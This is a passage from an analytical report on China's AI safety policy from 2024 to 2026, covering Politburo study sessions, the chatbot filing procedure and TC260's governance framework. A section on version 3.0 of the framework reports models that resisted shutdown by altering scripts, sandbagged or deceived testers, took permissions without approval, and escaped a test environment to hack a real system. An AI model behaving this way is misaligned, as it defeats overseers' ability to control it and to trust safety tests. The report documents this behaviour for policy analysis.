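The placement is their best evidence from the text. Sheehan argues that the neighbouring items point to large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial disasters and epidemics. The rest of the case concerns the people who advise the government. Sheehan writes that senior academics in China often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, while company executives are less willing or able to shape the debate. Several of the most prominent academics had given warnings:

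- Wen Gao, who had lectured to the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper on machines that improve themselves until they far surpass people. It described catastrophe as the default result without enough countermeasures.
- Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, co-signed a 2023 paper that raised the possibility of human extinction.
- Lan Xue, another signatory of the 2023 paper, chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which had called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control.

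On 17 July, while the Central Committee was in session, the state news agency Xinhua published an article about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and the danger that they might deceive people and escape control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* notes that the article drew on the 2023 paper. After the plenum, the party's newspaper *People's Daily* ran an opinion article that called for research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep general-purpose large models controllable. Sheehan considers this article much closer to Western discussions of AI safety than the official explanation was.

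This evidence makes it likely that people around the leadership knew the arguments about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show that the Central Committee accepted them. The experts disagreed. At a Shanghai conference in early July, Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Bowen Zhou, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. Item 51 also covers food and drug safety, so a danger did not have to be catastrophic to be included. By late August Sheehan was more cautious, and wrote that it was unclear exactly which risks the party had in mind.

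MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, quotes Xi publicly calling in 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". The drafters in 2024 did not use such words.

### Content and cyber control

Another view is that the plenum was extending China's existing controls over online content and computer networks. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, comes close to this view by treating the two AI passages as parts of one plan. It describes the supervision system as a means of managing generative AI, and interprets that system through the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee under the CAC issued that September. But it also reports that Politburo members and Chinese scientists had acknowledged that AI could be disastrous for humanity.

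The best evidence for this view is an interview that Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, gave Xinhua on 12 August about what the plenum meant for governing cyberspace. According to Concordia AI, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, and wanted to prevent leaks of personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations. He also promised to strengthen China's own large models and computing power. These were familiar concerns for his agency, and he did not mention AI escaping control. The priorities seem to have lasted. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators were still focused more on information security and content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

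The resolution's structure counts against the part of this view that concerns content. The resolution covers generative AI in the chapter on culture, beside public opinion, and AI safety three chapters later, beside disasters and disease. Sheehan says "with confidence" that the safety line does not refer to what generative AI writes, and this separation supports him. Zhuang's interview covered cyberspace policy as a whole, so his remarks on fake information may have been about item 40. His plans for testing and emergency response fit item 51 better.

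The part about cybersecurity is harder to dismiss, because the plenum's decision mentions cybersecurity and AI safety in the same sentence. An official could reasonably conclude that the AI safety system should deal with hackers who tamper with models or use them in attacks. Whatever the Central Committee intended, the view also helps predict who would do the early work, because the CAC already had the staff, the filing system and the standards committee.

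### One line among some 300 measures

Analysts may also have made too much of the line. ChinaTalk welcomed the mention of AI safety but judged that AI was not a central focus of the resolution. Geopolitechs, a specialist newsletter, discussed the document's technology policies at length, covering private companies, supply chains, data, universities and foreign investment, but left out both passages on managing AI. The Central Committee also promised new systems for personal bankruptcy, carbon labelling and childbirth subsidies, so its promise of one for AI safety does not necessarily show that leaders were alarmed about AI.

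The line was short and partly recycled, but it was more than a formality. The supervision system, a supporting measure for an industry in the 2017 plan, became a national security task for the whole party in 2024, and it was the only new system in its paragraph. The study guide also gave it one of its hundred or so questions, although the resolution had about three times as many measures. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that in the following months officials wrote AI safety into high-level plans for public safety and emergencies. That is what one would expect if they took its place in item 51 seriously.

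Chinese scholars responded to the line by proposing details for how to carry it out. Zhang and Li published their proposals in January 2025, in a university journal's section on studying the plenum. They wanted the government to lead the regulation of AI, with help from markets and community groups. As industrial economists, they also presented regulation as a way to remove institutional obstacles and release new economic growth, a reading that the line's broad wording allowed.

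Xi spoke to the Politburo about AI in April 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* called the plenum's reference to AI safety vague compared with his remarks, and ChinaTalk also found his language much more specific.

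## What Xi told the Politburo about AI in 2018 and 2025

Xi has led two Politburo study sessions on AI, the first on 31 October 2018 and the second on 25 April 2025. Both times he spoke mostly about mastering the technology and using it in the economy. In 2025 he also called the risks of AI unprecedented and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of danger early and respond to emergencies. The official summary does not specify these risks. Specialists disagree about how much his remarks on safety matter.

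### How a study session works

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, started the sessions after he became general secretary in 2002 and used them to consolidate his power, according to ChinaTalk. Each session lasts about two hours and covers one topic that the general secretary considers a priority. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, puts their frequency at about one every six weeks, usually on the afternoon after a full Politburo meeting. They have been slightly less frequent recently. The list in *People's Daily*, the CPC Central Committee's newspaper, runs from October 2022 to the 25th session in April 2026, or about one every seven or eight weeks.

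Party officials pick the lecturer and work with them on the text. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said he spent over three months preparing, and lecturers may rehearse as many as three times. ChinaTalk concludes that the lecturer's job is to deliver what Xi expects, and that a session mostly settles and publicizes a view he already holds. If so, the leaders have probably heard of a danger before a lecturer raises it.

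Xinhua's summary of a session, known in English as a readout, consists almost entirely of the main points of Xi's speech and leaves out the lecture and the members' discussion. DigiChina, a project now at Stanford University, translated the first AI readout in *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). It quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote in 2007 that the sessions are meant to send signals to lower officials, build consensus among the leaders, help carry out policy and improve the leaders' image.

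Those lower officials have to study the readout. In May 2025 Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) made the AI readout one of 12 required readings for all staff and students. Its optional readings included an essay on Xi's views of AI by Gao Wen, who had given the 2018 lecture. The same month, the party committee of Fujian province's drug regulator printed the readout in a study booklet, along with speeches on trade unions, young people and party discipline. Such study spreads Xi's phrases through the bureaucracy without giving officials such as drug inspectors any work to do on AI.

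Some sessions have had clearer results. In 2021 the industry ministry quoted from a 2019 session in its guidelines on blockchain, the technology behind digital currencies. A session on military governance in July 2023 came a few months before the party removed nine generals. ChinaTalk gives both examples, but warns that a session doesn't necessarily mean a change in policy.

### The two AI sessions compared

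The 2018 session came a year after the State Council's AI plan, and ChinaTalk presumes the session was meant to tell officials how to interpret and carry out the plan. The 2025 session followed the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose models had impressed foreign experts that winter. ChinaTalk points out that if officials began preparing for the session in January, they would have been ready by about April. Four days after the session, Xi visited a centre for AI start-ups in Shanghai.

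| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Official topic | Current state and trends of AI | Strengthening the development and supervision of AI |
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Main purpose | Seize the chance of a new technological revolution | Achieve self-reliance and put AI to practical use |
| Description of risk | "potential risks" | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
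| Instructions on safety | Assess and prevent risks; study legal, ethical and social problems; establish laws and ethical principles | Speed up laws, policies, norms for applications and ethical guidelines; build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| National security | Something to protect from the risks of AI | No mention |
| Other countries | Competitors in technology | Partners in setting global rules; developing countries to help |

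The most visible change is in the official topic, which in 2025 gave "supervision" (*jianguan*) equal standing with "development". The Central Committee had used the same word nine months earlier when it called for an AI safety supervision system.

The speech itself was less balanced. CSIS's bilingual *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* has six paragraphs on what Xi told the members. He began with China's progress and remaining weaknesses, then called for breakthroughs in high-end chips and basic software. He went on to data, computing power and the use of AI in industry, then to taxes, government procurement, finance and education. The fifth paragraph covers risk in two sentences, and the last covers international cooperation.

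Much of this repeated what he had told the Politburo in 2018, when he also wanted China to control core technologies and saw its huge market and data as advantages. By 2025 he had moved practical applications nearer the top and added AI as a tool for scientific research. He had also dropped his 2018 calls to use AI in elder care, smart cities and public security, which in that context means policing. The 2018 readout, though older, is more technical. It mentions deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, while the 2025 readout names no method or type of model.

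In both 2018 and 2025, Xi asked for AI to be *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控). *Anquan* can mean either "safe" or "secure", and the context does not make clear which he meant in either year. DigiChina translated the phrase as "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018, while CSET chose "safety" for the first word in 2025, so the difference in the English is not evidence that Xi moved from security to safety.

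As Sheehan had warned, "controllable" is just as ambiguous. In the 2025 paragraph on chips, Xi used the same word, *kekong*, to describe computer systems that do not depend on foreign suppliers.

### The two sentences on risk

The word "unprecedented" attracted the most attention. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI found that Chinese leaders had never before described AI risks in this way. The Chinese text uses slightly different phrases for the opportunities (*qian suo wei you*, "never before existed") and the risks (*qian suo wei yu*, "never before encountered"). CSET and CSIS translate both as "unprecedented". Xinhua, the state news agency, kept the difference in its English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), which translates them as "unprecedented" and "not seen before". The difference may be only stylistic. Either way, the phrase describes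 the risks as new without implying that they are catastrophic.

Wagner and Zhou also thought it unusual for such a high-level document to have a whole paragraph on safety. Xi's remarks on risk in 2018 were about as long as the 2025 paragraph, and also two sentences, but they came at the end of a paragraph about living standards, after health care and smart cities.

In 2018 Xi called for new laws on AI and research into its legal and ethical problems. In 2025 he told officials to speed up work on the laws. He also told them to build a system for technical monitoring to show what AI systems are doing, early warning to alert officials before harm spreads, and emergency response, with people and plans ready for when prevention fails.

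Concordia AI found this unusually specific, but it was specific only by the standards of high-level party documents. The readout does not give an agency in charge, a deadline or a threshold for issuing a warning. The idea had also appeared in earlier documents. The State Council's 2017 plan had asked for an early warning mechanism for AI, and the Third Plenum had used nearly the same wording as Xi to call for a system to monitor, warn of and respond to risks in science and technology generally. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the national emergency plan that the government revised in February 2025. Xi added his own authority and applied the idea directly to AI.

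### Prevention and the February 2025 session

Although AI was by then an official field of national security, the April readout does not mention national security. Xi had addressed national security eight weeks earlier, on 28 February, at a session on the "Peaceful China" programme, which covers policing, public safety and social stability. He told the Politburo to carry out the comprehensive national security concept without wavering.

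In the passage on risk, Xi put political security first, as the doctrine does, and then asked for public safety work to shift towards prevention. CSIS describes this as a change from "reactive response" to "proactive prevention", though the Chinese text has no equivalent of "reactive response". His list of areas that needed more effort, which ends with AI, closely follows item 51 of the Third Plenum's resolution but omits biological risks.

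At the February session Xi wanted officials to stop accidents and attacks before they happen, and at the April session he described the equipment they would need to do that for AI. But most of what he said about prevention in February had little to do with technology. He wanted more neighbourhood volunteers, and he praised the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era practice of having local people settle disputes before they reach the authorities. AI was one item in a list in February, and he gave no instruction that applied to it alone.

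### How much weight the safety lines bear

Webster and Loke's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum on DigiChina's website, collects comments on the April session from eight specialists. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment put the most weight on Xi's remarks about safety. He considered them Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date, and expected new regulation soon. He also thought they lent credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a new body that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

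An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk agreed, and pointed to documents the association had handed out at an AI summit in Paris two months before the session. The documents proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The contributor thought Xi's speech echoed this language, and concluded that scientists worried about such risks, among them Andrew Yao and Lan Xue, had gained the attention of the party's top leaders. That conclusion goes too far, because early warning is standard language in Chinese emergency planning, and Xue himself had lectured to the Politburo on emergency management in 2019. Xi's wording could have come from that field as easily as from debates about advanced AI.

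Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. She noted that the readout does not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that Zheng is an older kind of machine learning researcher, with a background in computer vision. Concordia AI added that he has rarely discussed large models in public. Both took his selection as a sign that the most advanced models were not the main subject.

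ChinaTalk's contributor drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the choice of Zheng. Zheng has said that technology caused disasters for humanity in the past and has called AI a double-edged sword, but the government also calls it that. Gao, who lectured before him, co-wrote the 2021 paper on self-improving machines, but that was three years after his lecture. Neither lecture is public, so the choice of speaker is weak evidence for either side.

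Other contributors to the forum thought the session had a different main focus. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read the passage on chips as a direct answer to American export controls and thought the leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China hopes to compete by spreading AI through its economy rather than by racing to build AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, a think tank on US-China relations, argued that Beijing would accept even AGI if it were economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, saw the session as a response to the same economic and geopolitical pressures that other governments face.

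These readings fit the speech's balance of topics better than Singer's does, but they don't rule his out, because Xi can want both development and security.

Singer also took Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" as a sign that ideas from the international safety debate were reaching Chinese policy, because Chinese and foreign scientists had used the phrase in a joint statement in Venice in 2024. ChinaTalk's contributor thought the link plausible but noted that the meaning had changed. The scientists had called AI safety a public good because every country gains when one prevents a disaster, whereas Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself, in a passage on helping developing countries. Xi also said "international", which Xinhua translated as "global".

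The text best supports Wagner and Zhou's reading. They judged that Xi had amplified China's existing AI safety policy without redirecting it. They considered it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered the risks of the most advanced models. They were also unsure that the session would speed anything up, because the agencies that write standards already had detailed work plans. Singer's forecast is hard to test for the same reason. Regulators issued new rules and standards over the following year, but they may have planned some of them before Xi spoke. In ChinaTalk's view, the Third Plenum's supervision system had still produced nothing of substance by spring 2025, and only action would show whether the leaders were serious.

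### What a readout can leave out

A later session shows that the official readout can omit much of Xi's speech. On 30 January 2026 the Politburo studied "future industries" with Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. According to the readout in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi asked officials to balance development and security and to "guard against related risks".

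About four months later the CPC Central Committee's journal *Qiushi* printed the speech itself, in which Xi was much more explicit. He repeated the April 2025 formula of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and he named the risks as technology going out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and misuse of data.

Xi's remark about technology getting out of control applied to quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and "embodied intelligence", which means AI in robots and other machines. It could therefore refer to an engineered microbe as well as a robot. Even so, Xi had raised loss of control in front of the Politburo, and the readout did not mention it.

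The omission makes a topic's absence from the April 2025 readout weaker evidence that the session didn't cover it. Toner was right that the readout doesn't mention large language models or AGI, but Xi or Zheng may have discussed them. It would be equally unwise to assume that Xi said what an analyst hopes or fears. Readouts are good evidence of what the party wants officials to repeat, but much weaker evidence of what the leaders believe, and they don't show whether anyone at the session disagreed.

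Xi admitted in April 2025 that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. CSIS and Xinhua include this sentence in English, but CSET's translation omits it, though it otherwise follows the Chinese closely.

### Party meetings since April 2025

The next five study sessions covered party discipline, religion, the governance of online content, future industries and disaster relief, but none was about AI as such. The 27th session, on 30 July 2026, was about defence. Xi told the Politburo to make more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology, and the readout does not mention the safety of such systems.

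None of the Politburo's ordinary meetings between April 2025 and June 2026 had AI as its theme, according to the CPC Central Committee's newspaper, which lists their main subjects. AI did come up under other headings. At a meeting on the economy on 30 July 2026, the Politburo called for progress on "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through the economy, and for new forms of "intelligent economy". It then asked for a better system of AI governance. As in April 2023, the short phrase about managing AI was part of a passage about growth.

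The cabinet held its own study session on AI on 11 February 2026. Premier Li Qiang called for a comprehensive push in innovation, industry and applications, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

The Central Committee returned to AI at its Fourth Plenum in October 2025, when it adopted recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). It called for stronger AI governance and for better laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines, the same four items Xi had listed in April. The national security section lists AI with networks, data, biology and outer space as emerging fields in which China should build up its capabilities. Neither passage specifies a danger or a test that models must pass. Officials were soon studying these texts too. Beijing Institute of Technology's *2025年12月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2025), a collection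 for party members in one of its schools, contains the recommendations, Xi's explanation of them and the plenum's communiqué. The Politburo discussed the draft of the full plan on 27 February 2026, before the State Council submitted it to the National People's Congress.

At its next plenum, from 26 to 29 October 2026, the CPC Central Committee instead adopted a decision on strict governance of the party.

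Xi made his plainest public remarks on loss of control outside these meetings, to an audience of foreign guests and Chinese officials at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to a Xinhua commentary published that day, he argued that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures to prevent loss of control. The commentator linked this to the now familiar monitoring, warning and response, and wanted AI kept under human control at all times. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, also drew on Xi's words when writing about AI that year.

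Two days after the speech, an article by a commentator for *Qiushi*, the journal of the CPC Central Committee, explained it rather differently. The article used Xi's image of AI as a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Its examples of risk were biased algorithms, feeds that confine people to a single point of view, and data abuse. It called for risk assessment and emergency response but did not mention AI escaping human control. On 29 July, the party committee of Jishou University in Hunan province put the speech first on its agenda.

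## Rules and standards written since the plenum

By December 2026, China's "AI safety supervision system" was a collection of laws, regulations, standards and guidance, with no single rule bearing that name. One of its most important parts was older than the plenum. These documents differ greatly in force. Only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee can pass national laws. The CAC and the ministries issue regulations, which bind companies. Guidance is only advice. National standards are either mandatory or recommended, and companies can ignore a recommended one unless a regulator makes it part of a procedure.

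| Part | Type | Date | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | Regulation | In force since August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | Law | In force since January 2026 | The state; no new duties for developers |
| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | Regulation, with a mandatory standard | In force since September 2025 | Online services that produce or spread such content |
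| AI ethics review measures | Regulation, on a trial basis | April 2026 | Organizations that research and develop AI |
| National emergency plan | Party and government plan | Revised February 2025 | Officials |
| Security requirements for generative AI | Recommended standard | In force since November 2025 | In practice, companies seeking approval for a chatbot |
| Guide to AI incidents | Guidance | September 2025 | Nobody |
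| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Nobody |
| Ethics-safety guidelines | Guidance | May 2026 | Nobody |

The table leaves out rules on narrower subjects, such as a ban on romantic AI companions for children, which Concordia AI covers in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The government also proposed export controls on AI technology in October 2026. Concordia AI does not expect these controls to end the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

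### How a chatbot gets approval

The details of the security assessment and filing that the 2023 measures require come from the document that TC260 published in February 2024, and from the CAC's notices. The usual steps are these:

1. The company decides whether its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Almost any chatbot open to the public could fit that description.
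2. It assesses the training data, either by itself or with a testing firm. Staff check at least 4,000 samples by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
3. It tests the model's answers. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, from which it draws at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.
4. It tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set that it ought to answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid them altogether.
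5. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, keyword list, test questions and rules for annotating data.
6. The provincial office reviews the application and forwards it to the CAC in Beijing, which makes its own checks and can ask for changes.
7. If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list and issues a number that the company has to display.

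Under a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the company must also file its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service. This separate, simpler filing covers what the algorithm does and how the company has assessed it.

Officials call the main procedure "filing" (*beian*, 备案) and avoid the word "licensing". The difference is small for a company launching a chatbot, because it must first wait for the CAC's answer. Apps built on a model that has already been filed only have to register with the provincial office. By the end of 2024, the CAC had listed 302 services under the full procedure, and provincial offices had registered 105 apps that year under the lighter one.

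TC260's document lists 31 risks for companies to test, in five groups: content that violates socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine. In April 2025 the authorities issued a revised version as a recommended national standard, together with two standards on training data and its annotation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the final standards still focused on current harms rather than emerging risks from the most advanced models. The filing procedure is demanding, but it still does not require tests for deception or weapons knowledge, and the 2023 exemption for research and internal use remains.

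### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature approved the first amendment to the 2017 Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and the amended law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its one article on AI, Article 20, commits the state to supporting basic research and key algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and *anquan jianguan* (安全监管), or safety supervision. The article's second paragraph encourages using AI to protect networks.

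*Anquan jianguan* is also the core of the plenum's phrase. The article gave the party's call for AI safety supervision a basis in national law, 15 months after the Central Committee made it. It lists research and infrastructure first and supervision near the end, an order typical of the party's pairing of development and security. Xinhua (2025) reports that Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the legislature, described the article as a response to demand for both governing and developing AI.

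Both paragraphs of the article on AI have "the state" as their subject. The article does not require companies to test their models, ask for permission to train them or report accidents, and it does not name a regulator. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that the amendment creates no new binding duties for AI developers. Lawmakers raised fines elsewhere in the law, and serious offenders can lose their business licences, but companies cannot breach the article on AI because it gives them no duties. AI companies must still obey the rest of the law, like any other network operator.

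Some of those involved wanted more than the article provides. Hao Ping, a member of the legislature's Standing Committee, asked for a legal framework to ensure AI meets security standards, with advance assessments and continuous monitoring. Regulators can cite the article if they write such rules later.

Lawmakers may have put AI into a law on cybersecurity for convenience, since the law was already under revision and adding an article was much quicker than passing a new law. The choice also fits the view that China treats AI safety as an extension of network security, but convenience is a simpler explanation.

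### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published the most detailed official account of AI risks in China, and has revised it every September. All three versions are guidance. The CAC directs the committee, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the documents as the CAC's way of steering the industry without writing new binding law.

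The first version came out on 9 September 2024, less than two months after the plenum. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) reproduces the English text, in which TC260 presents the framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi's diplomatic proposal of 2023, rather than as a result of the plenum. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice for version 3.0, again mentioned the Initiative and not the plenum. The framework does much of what a supervision system would be expected to do, but TC260 has been writing partly for foreign readers from the start.

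In version 1.0, TC260 divided risks into two classes: those inherent in the technology, such as biased data or models that nobody can explain, and those that arise from its use. Loss of control was the last item in the second class, under ethics. TC260 said that AI might in future obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from people.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the committee kept the structure but divided the risks more finely and added principles for grading them. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, which slightly overstates the force of version 2.0 because compliance is voluntary.

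In 2025, TC260 also added a third class of risk, for AI's wider effects on society, which China Daily reported as a first. The new class includes employment, inequality and loss of control, which version 1.0 had already covered under the heading of ethics. More importantly, TC260 made preventing loss of control one of its five governing principles and wrote at greater length about weapons. It warned that models trained on broad collections of text may absorb basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that terrorists could extract this knowledge from the models.

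Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read version 2.0 as a guide to the thinking of China's technical experts and policy advisers, and found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. That reading is right, because the framework shows what a large group of specialists could agree on with the CAC's approval. It carries less weight than a decision by the leadership but more than the opinion of a few scientists.

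### The risks in version 3.0

TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in Chinese and English on 14 September 2026. Its drafters included two CAC institutions, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a centre for data and technical support, as well as research institutes and companies. They explain in the preface that AI has moved from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks", and most of the new material is about what can go wrong when AI carries out tasks.

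The three classes of risk are now these:

| Class | Where the risk comes from | Examples in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent (内生) | Flaws in models, algorithms, data, chips and software | False answers, poisoned training data, models that evade their safeguards, foreign suppliers cutting off chips |
| Application (应用) | Errors in use, misuse and deliberate abuse | Agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
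| Derivative (衍生) | Effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | Disruption of social structures, AI that escapes human control |

The official English calls the third class "secondary" in one chapter heading and "derivative" in another. It translates *anquan* as "safety" in the main headings, although the subjects under them include hackers, stolen models and American-style export controls. TC260 lists export controls as a "supply chain" risk, in the same class as models that give false answers, and accuses certain countries of using technological monopolies to cut others off from chips, software and tools. It therefore treats protecting the AI industry from foreign cutoffs as part of AI safety.

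TC260 sees risks in both closed and open models. It points out that developers of closed models set the safeguards alone, so outsiders cannot easily check them, while users of open models can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. The framework also lists things people must not do when downloading and using open-source models, according to an interview with Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The interviewer called these "red lines", but the framework is only guidance, so no one can be punished under it for crossing them.

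### Grading

The grading principles, which have their own appendix, call for stricter safety measures where the risk is greater. TC260 lists three factors to consider: the setting in which people use the system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. For instance, a translation app for tourists would rank low on setting, while a highly autonomous system running part of a power grid would rank high on both setting and intelligence.

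CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from state radio and television, describes matching measures to risk levels as one of the main changes of emphasis in version 3.0. Wen said the aim was a dynamic balance, with stricter measures where developers find higher risks and lighter ones elsewhere.

TC260's approach differs from one the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology proposed in 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the academy ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control only "medium-low" priority because the harm, though very great, seemed unlikely in the near term. TC260's three main criteria do not include likelihood, so a very capable system in wide use would get a high grade even if experts thought an accident improbable.

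A TC260 grade has few consequences so far. The CAC's filing procedure for chatbots still depends on whether a service can influence the public, not on TC260's three criteria.

### Agents and robots

In version 3.0, TC260 lists the risks of AI agents as a separate group and divides them by the stages of an agent's work. An agent may have too many permissions, or an attacker may steal its identity. It may misunderstand its goal or drift from it while planning. The tools it calls may contain malicious code. Its memory may contain errors or false information that someone planted.

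Robots and other machines with built-in AI form another group. The kind of error that leads a chatbot to mislead its user can injure a patient if a surgical robot makes it. TC260 is also concerned about machines that work together, such as warehouse robots or connected cars, because a fault in one can spread to the rest.

The appendix on agents, "Agentic AI risk management framework", takes up 14 pages of the English text, more than the other two appendices combined. Standards for agents are likely to follow. Concordia AI describes a report from early 2026 that proposed eight, including standards on testing, connections between agents and multi-agent systems. The report mostly covered practical risks, such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, but it also proposed limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. TC260 had already made agents one of its six priorities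 for AI safety standards in 2026.

In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen called the separate treatment of agents and robots a structural shift. He argued that internet regulators used to worry about human behaviour moving online, but agents now act online with effects in the physical world.

### Loss of control and self-improvement

Loss of control, previously a single item at the end of a list, appears in all three classes of risk in TC260's latest version. Under inherent risks, TC260 warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, acquire permissions and resources without approval, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. The application risks include an agent that starts a cyberattack by itself in pursuit of a legitimate goal. The derivative risks include AI that escapes human control altogether.

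TC260 supports the first of these with a boxed summary of industry reports. Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. In another case, a model broke out of its test environment to get a better score and hacked into a real system outside. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and safety test results harder to trust.

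The committee wrote in 2024 about machines that might one day become self-aware, but in 2026 it wrote about things that models had already done and explained them without referring to consciousness.

In the preface, TC260 observes a "self-accelerating trend" in which models learn and optimize by themselves, and uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which means AI that improves its own ability to improve itself. It asks "whether the speed and direction of technological evolution may exceed human anticipation and control" and says this "demands attention and vigilance". The preface does not propose to slow or limit such work, and the chapter on principles describes promoting innovation as the first priority.

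That chapter also contains the framework's most direct statements of purpose. TC260 wants research into shared international norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The framework's fifth principle, officially translated as "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", repeats almost word for word what Xi told the World AI Conference in July. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control.

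The standards committee, TC260, may also have influenced Xi's language. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on Xi's speech, notes that he distinguished between inherent (*neisheng*, 内生) and secondary (*yansheng*, 衍生) risks. TC260 had organized its framework around the same two terms, along with application risks, a year earlier. Xi's speechwriters could have taken the terms from the framework, or they and TC260 could both have taken them from elsewhere.

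Foreign readers have cited these passages as evidence that China takes the danger seriously. MIRI quotes the lines on self-improvement in its list of Chinese signals about international cooperation. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), published on the day of the release, reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried researchers at the American company Anthropic. The quotations are accurate, but the guidance is voluntary, and the strongest quotations come from its preface and list of principles. A later section discusses whether China's rules as a whole cover such risks.

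### Emergency response

The Central Committee and the State Council revised the national emergency plan in February 2025. It is a general plan for officials and sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social order. Officials wrote AI safety into this and other plans after the plenum, but they did not make AI a fifth type of emergency. If a fault in an AI system stopped trains or cut off electricity, officials could respond to it as an accident.

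TC260 set out the details in a guide it published in September 2025. According to Concordia AI, the guide sorts AI security incidents into three types and four levels of severity. Chinese law also uses four levels for natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies. A shared scale would help companies and local governments agree quickly on how serious an incident is and who needs to know about it.

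The guide is voluntary, but a CAC regulation that took effect in November 2025 requires network operators to report cybersecurity incidents. Ordinary operators have four hours to report an incident of the second-lowest level or above, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. An AI company would have to report a hacker who stole user data, or an agent that broke into another company's network. It is much less clear whether it would have to report a model that deceived its testers in the laboratory, because the deception may not have harmed any network.

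### Ethics review

Ethics review could in theory cover the research that the chatbot measures leave out. Since December 2023, China's general measures on science and technology ethics review have required research institutions, universities and companies that work in sensitive fields, including AI, to set up an ethics committee. The committee must approve certain projects before they begin.

Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. Three of the types on the official list are mainly about AI:

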